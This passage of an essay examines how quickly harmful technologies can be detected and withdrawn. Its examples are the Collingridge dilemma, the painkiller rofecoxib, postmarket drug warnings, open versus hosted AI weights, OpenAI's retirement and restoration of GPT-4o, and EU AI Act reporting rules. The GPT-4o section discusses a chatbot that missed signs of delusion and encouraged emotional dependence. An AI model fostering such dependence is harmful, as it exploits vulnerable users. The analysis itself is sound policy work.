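where K is the harm that continues after the withdrawal because nobody can reverse it. For DES, K included the cancers that appeared in daughters after doctors had stopped prescribing the drug to pregnant women.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a medical chatbot, and one in 100,000 leads to an injury, or 100 injuries a month. Doctors take six months to notice a pattern and three more to trace it to the chatbot, and the company takes another month to withdraw it. By then 1,000 people have been hurt. If another 200 are hurt later because they still follow the chatbot's advice, the total is 1,200.

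Halving the time it takes to detect the harm would prevent 300 of these injuries, while halving the time it takes to reverse the choice would prevent only 50. Being able to switch off a product in minutes does little for a company if nobody knows the product is causing harm.

If use of the chatbot grows, more people are hurt in the later months. If use starts at the same level but doubles every three months, about 3,900 people are hurt in the ten months instead of 1,000, and about 900 of them in the final month. Halving the time to reverse would then prevent nearly 480 injuries. Successful products tend to grow, so harm that surfaces late often does so when the most people are exposed to it.

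### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a choice becomes harder to reverse while people wait for evidence that they need to reverse it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is apparent, he continued, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

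David Collingridge's main example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Seventy years later, people knew about these effects but found it very hard to do anything about them.

Collingridge used the term *entrenchment* to explain why a technology becomes hard to change. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Roads, filling stations and suburbs, for example, are all built around cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that people and companies come to have an interest in keeping a widely used technology.

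Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer choices that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his signs of a technology that will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. Many small power stations are easier to correct than a few huge ones, though society loses some economies of scale. Following this advice shortens the time to reverse in the formula above, and a selector can follow it without knowing what the harm will be.

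Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the advice requires the foresight Collingridge says we lack. Keeping a choice correctable costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or the cost of failing to. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy makes a more modest recommendation to develop several options when little is known and make sure some are easy to correct.

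Croy is right that a selector cannot calculate how much to pay, but ranking candidates by how easy they are to withdraw takes less knowledge. A selector can tell that a dam is harder to remove than a rented generator without knowing what harm either will cause. If two candidates look about equally good, the one that is easier to withdraw is the better choice.

Regulators have since done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that they have coped fairly well with new technologies whose dangers were familiar, because even a new engine emits known pollutants. In aviation and nuclear power, where failures are hard to predict, they have relied on layers of backup and a limited number of closely watched operators. They have had the most trouble when scientists discovered that something already in wide use did harm in a new way, as when they found that chlorofluorocarbons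 destroy the ozone layer. Even the successes tended to come late. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

Other critics think Collingridge had too narrow a view of who controls a technology. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that the dilemma assumes outsiders steer a finished technology, whereas researchers and their funders can debate its purposes from the start. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have influence over it, but did not explain how to identify them or give them that influence. He did recognize that relying on a few experts can delay correction. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to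 a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

### Rofecoxib

Selectors can also take years to reverse a choice that is technically easy to reverse. A drug company can stop selling a pill within days, and patients can usually take another one instead. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long it can take just to attribute harm to a drug.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The drug was supposed to cause less damage to the stomach and gut than older painkillers. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes VIGOR, the trial in which Merck tested this. In it, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The two relieved arthritis about equally well, and rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious gut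 injuries.

Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the people taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the FDA received these results in June 2000. In groups of about 4,000 people, that is roughly 20 heart attacks compared with 4. If the two drugs carried the same risk, a split at least that uneven would happen in about one in 650 trials.

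VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. Aspirin prevents at most about a third of heart attacks. If naproxen did the same and rofecoxib had no effect, there would be about 1.5 heart attacks on rofecoxib for each one on naproxen. The ratio in VIGOR was five. But with so few cases, the true ratio could have been as low as about 1.7, so the naproxen explanation was unlikely but not absurd.

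A trial of a similar drug, celecoxib, also made the evidence harder to interpret. It found no increase in cardiovascular risk, but *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* notes that the trial allowed patients to take low-dose aspirin and that one of its comparison drugs was ibuprofen, which researchers later suspected of weakening aspirin's protection.

Critics urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but it required only changes to the label, which added warnings about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. The evidence that settled the safety question came later from APPROVe, a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to test whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* gives 46 events caused by blood clots in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The risk rose after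 18 months of treatment, at doses lower than those used in VIGOR. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Rofecoxib was on the US market for about 64 months. The FDA had the VIGOR results after the first 13, and people disputed what they meant for the remaining 51. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites Graham and others, who put the possible American toll at as many as 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. If these events were spread evenly over the 64 months, each month of delay would have led to as many as 1,900 events. The estimate is an extrapolation, and use of the drug varied, but the delay clearly harmed many people even if the true number was much lower.

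### When the evidence was sufficient

The evidence needed depended on the decision. Researchers needed a placebo comparison to show that rofecoxib was worse for the heart than no drug at all. A doctor choosing between rofecoxib and naproxen did not need to know whether rofecoxib raised the risk of a heart attack or naproxen lowered it, because in either case a patient like those in VIGOR had about five times the risk on rofecoxib. For patients who could take naproxen, the comparison was already informative in 2000. The doctor still had to weigh it against rofecoxib's lower risk of gut injury, since gut injury could have been the greater danger for some patients.

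There was also a strong case in 2000 for starting a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks. Even if the risk took 18 months to appear, such a trial could well have settled the matter before September 2004.

Routine medical records might have helped too. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026) used British records to compare current users of the drug with past users. Current users had an estimated 1.48 times the risk in the second year after launch (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.32) and 1.46 times the risk in the third (1.18 to 1.81). The increase became statistically significant only in the third year, so a regulator who waited for significance would have waited another year for a more precise estimate of almost the same size. The records would have revealed the problem later than VIGOR did, but they would have usefully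 corroborated it long before APPROVe.

Merck also partly controlled what evidence other people could see. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another Merck trial of rofecoxib whose published report left out some participants' deaths. The report's first author said that Merck had written the initial paper and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me". When the company that profits from a candidate also holds most of the evidence, attributing harm to the candidate can take much longer than is scientifically necessary.

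### How often drugs need correcting

Rofecoxib was unusual in how much harm it may have done, but serious safety concerns often emerge after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) were withdrawn over safety, received a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or were the subject of a public safety communication. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

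Only three of the 222 were withdrawn for safety. Canada's record is similar. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 19 of the 528 new active substances approved there from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Regulators usually keep the drug on the market and update the information given to doctors, or change which patients it is recommended for. This works well when the harm affects an identifiable group, because other patients keep the benefit.

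Studies that count milder actions get much higher figures. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence, and found that 36 (69%) later had a safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing's team did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication.

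All these figures count only problems that people found and acted on. They leave out harms that nobody has traced to a drug, so the first years after approval look safer than they are. An earlier study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that most new boxed warnings on these drugs, which are laboratory-made antibodies, came after a milder FDA warning about the same danger, with a median gap of 3.6 years. While the evidence is still uncertain, a selector can use a mild warning to limit exposure rather than do nothing or withdraw the drug.

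### Hosted models and released weights

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an example from June 2025. The company released a new version of its model o4-mini that was intended to change the length of answers. Automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version less than a week after the release. The rollback of GPT-4o two months earlier was similarly quick. All three times in the formula can be short when a fault shows up promptly in a company's own data.

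Nobody can recall an open-weight model in this way. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people to run and customise on their own infrastructure. If a serious fault appeared in one of them, the company could stop distributing it, warn users and offer a better version, but it could not delete the copies on other people's machines.

Suppose a model does 100 units of harm a month, and its developer withdraws it after six months. If the developer hosts the model, the harm stops at 600 units. If the developer has released the weights and 10% of the use continues, the remaining copies do 10 units a month, which adds another 600 over the next five years. The users who keep the old version may also be the most dangerous, because someone who runs a model to get help with an attack has no reason to install a version that won't give it.

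Releasing the weights also slows detection, because the developer no longer sees how people use the model. A developer that hosts the model itself can monitor conversations. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company checks for misalignment during GPT-6 Astra's agent work in supported requests and can stop a conversation for review.

Open weights also have advantages that a selector has to count. Researchers outside the company can study the model, and users keep it if the company changes its mind. But users keep it because released weights are hard to recall, so the developer cannot make recall easier without losing this advantage. Hosting the model for a period before releasing the weights would at least let the developer find the faults that appear early while it could still withdraw the model.

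### The return of GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o shows that a choice can be hard to reverse even when a company has complete technical control. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) collects users' reactions. Many were very unhappy, and some said that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, emotional nuance and role-play, and that GPT-5 felt different.

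The next day Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paid Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o partly to spare users from choosing among a confusing list of models, not because of harm. But shortly before, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then restored the model, partly because, as OpenAI (2026) later explained, some paying users preferred its conversational style and warmth and wanted more time to move their work to other models.

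This is entrenchment in people's habits and feelings rather than in roads or factories. It is a particular problem for premise 4, because the quality that may have caused harm also made the model harder to withdraw. Unlike a drug that damages the liver, a chatbot that encourages dependence makes people want to keep using it, and the most dependent users may object most strongly to withdrawing it.

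Their objections also point to a risk in reversing the choice. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology ethics, as saying that people who already rely on a model for advice about their lives may suffer if the company takes it away without warning. A gradual reversal, however, prolongs exposure to the original harm.

OpenAI announced the second retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after the first attempt. By then OpenAI had made newer models warmer and given users more ways to adjust their tone. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April.

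The company justified the decision partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how attached people were, because only paying users had been able to choose the model since August, and the share among them must have been higher.

Other companies' software could still use some versions after that. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February as the planned removal date for one of them, chatgpt-4o-latest. Two older versions, from August and November 2024, remain available to developers until 14 January 2027. OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, although safety concerns can shorten this. The notice period helps customers whose products depend on the model, but it counts as time to reverse in the formula.

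### Choosing successors without the evidence

The selector may have more than one candidate to withdraw. AI companies release models so often that they may choose several successors before a slow harm from the first model becomes visible. If the harm takes six months to appear and a company releases a model every two months, it will choose about three successors without evidence of the harm.

These numbers are realistic. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's changelog for developers and leaves out smaller and specialised models.

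| Model | Release | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

OpenAI released three successors to GPT-5.4 within six months. The average interval between releases is 65 days. At that pace, a harm that takes 18 months to appear, as rofecoxib's did in the APPROVe trial, would surface after about eight successors had been released.

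Replacing a model quickly limits the harm only from faults that its successors don't share. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its release, so a fault found only in that model would have had little time to do damage there. But successors often share their predecessors' faults, because the company trains them in similar ways and selects them by similar measures.

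Suppose that selecting for user approval makes each release do one more unit of harm a month than the last. Models released in months 0, 2, 4 and 6 then do 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of harm a month. When the first model's harm becomes visible in month 6, the selector sees one unit of harm a month, but the model now in use does four. Even if the selector immediately replaces that model with a harmless one, harm from the earlier models will continue to surface until month 12.

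Rapid replacement also makes it harder for researchers to tell which model caused a harm. A person who becomes lonelier over six months of using a chatbot may have talked to three different models in that time. Keeping some willing users on one model for longer would help, if the company could do so safely.

Reverting also gets harder over time. The last version without the fault may be four releases old, and restoring it would mean giving up every improvement made since. For this reason, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back only as far as the late-March version in April 2025. A company can avoid some of this loss by recording what it changed in each release, so that it can remove a harmful change and keep the others. This is difficult with trained models because the changes interact.

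### Laws on monitoring and reporting

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to shorten some of these delays. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. They must report an incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, or ten days for a death.

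The "reasonable likelihood" standard is a sensible response to cases like rofecoxib, since a provider cannot wait years for proof before telling anyone. However, the deadline starts only when the provider knows about an incident, so it does little for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a slight increase in loneliness, where no single case looks like an incident. For those harms, the duty to monitor matters more than the duty to report, and its value depends on whether providers measure the right things.

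Under the original Act, most high-risk rules were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems, which would in practice postpone these duties too. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers many of the systems that have been in use long enough for slow harms to appear.

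The Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models started earlier. Since August 2025, providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and the Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall such a model. An order like this could end the use of a hosted model within hours, but if the weights have been released, existing copies would still run even if the provider complied fully.
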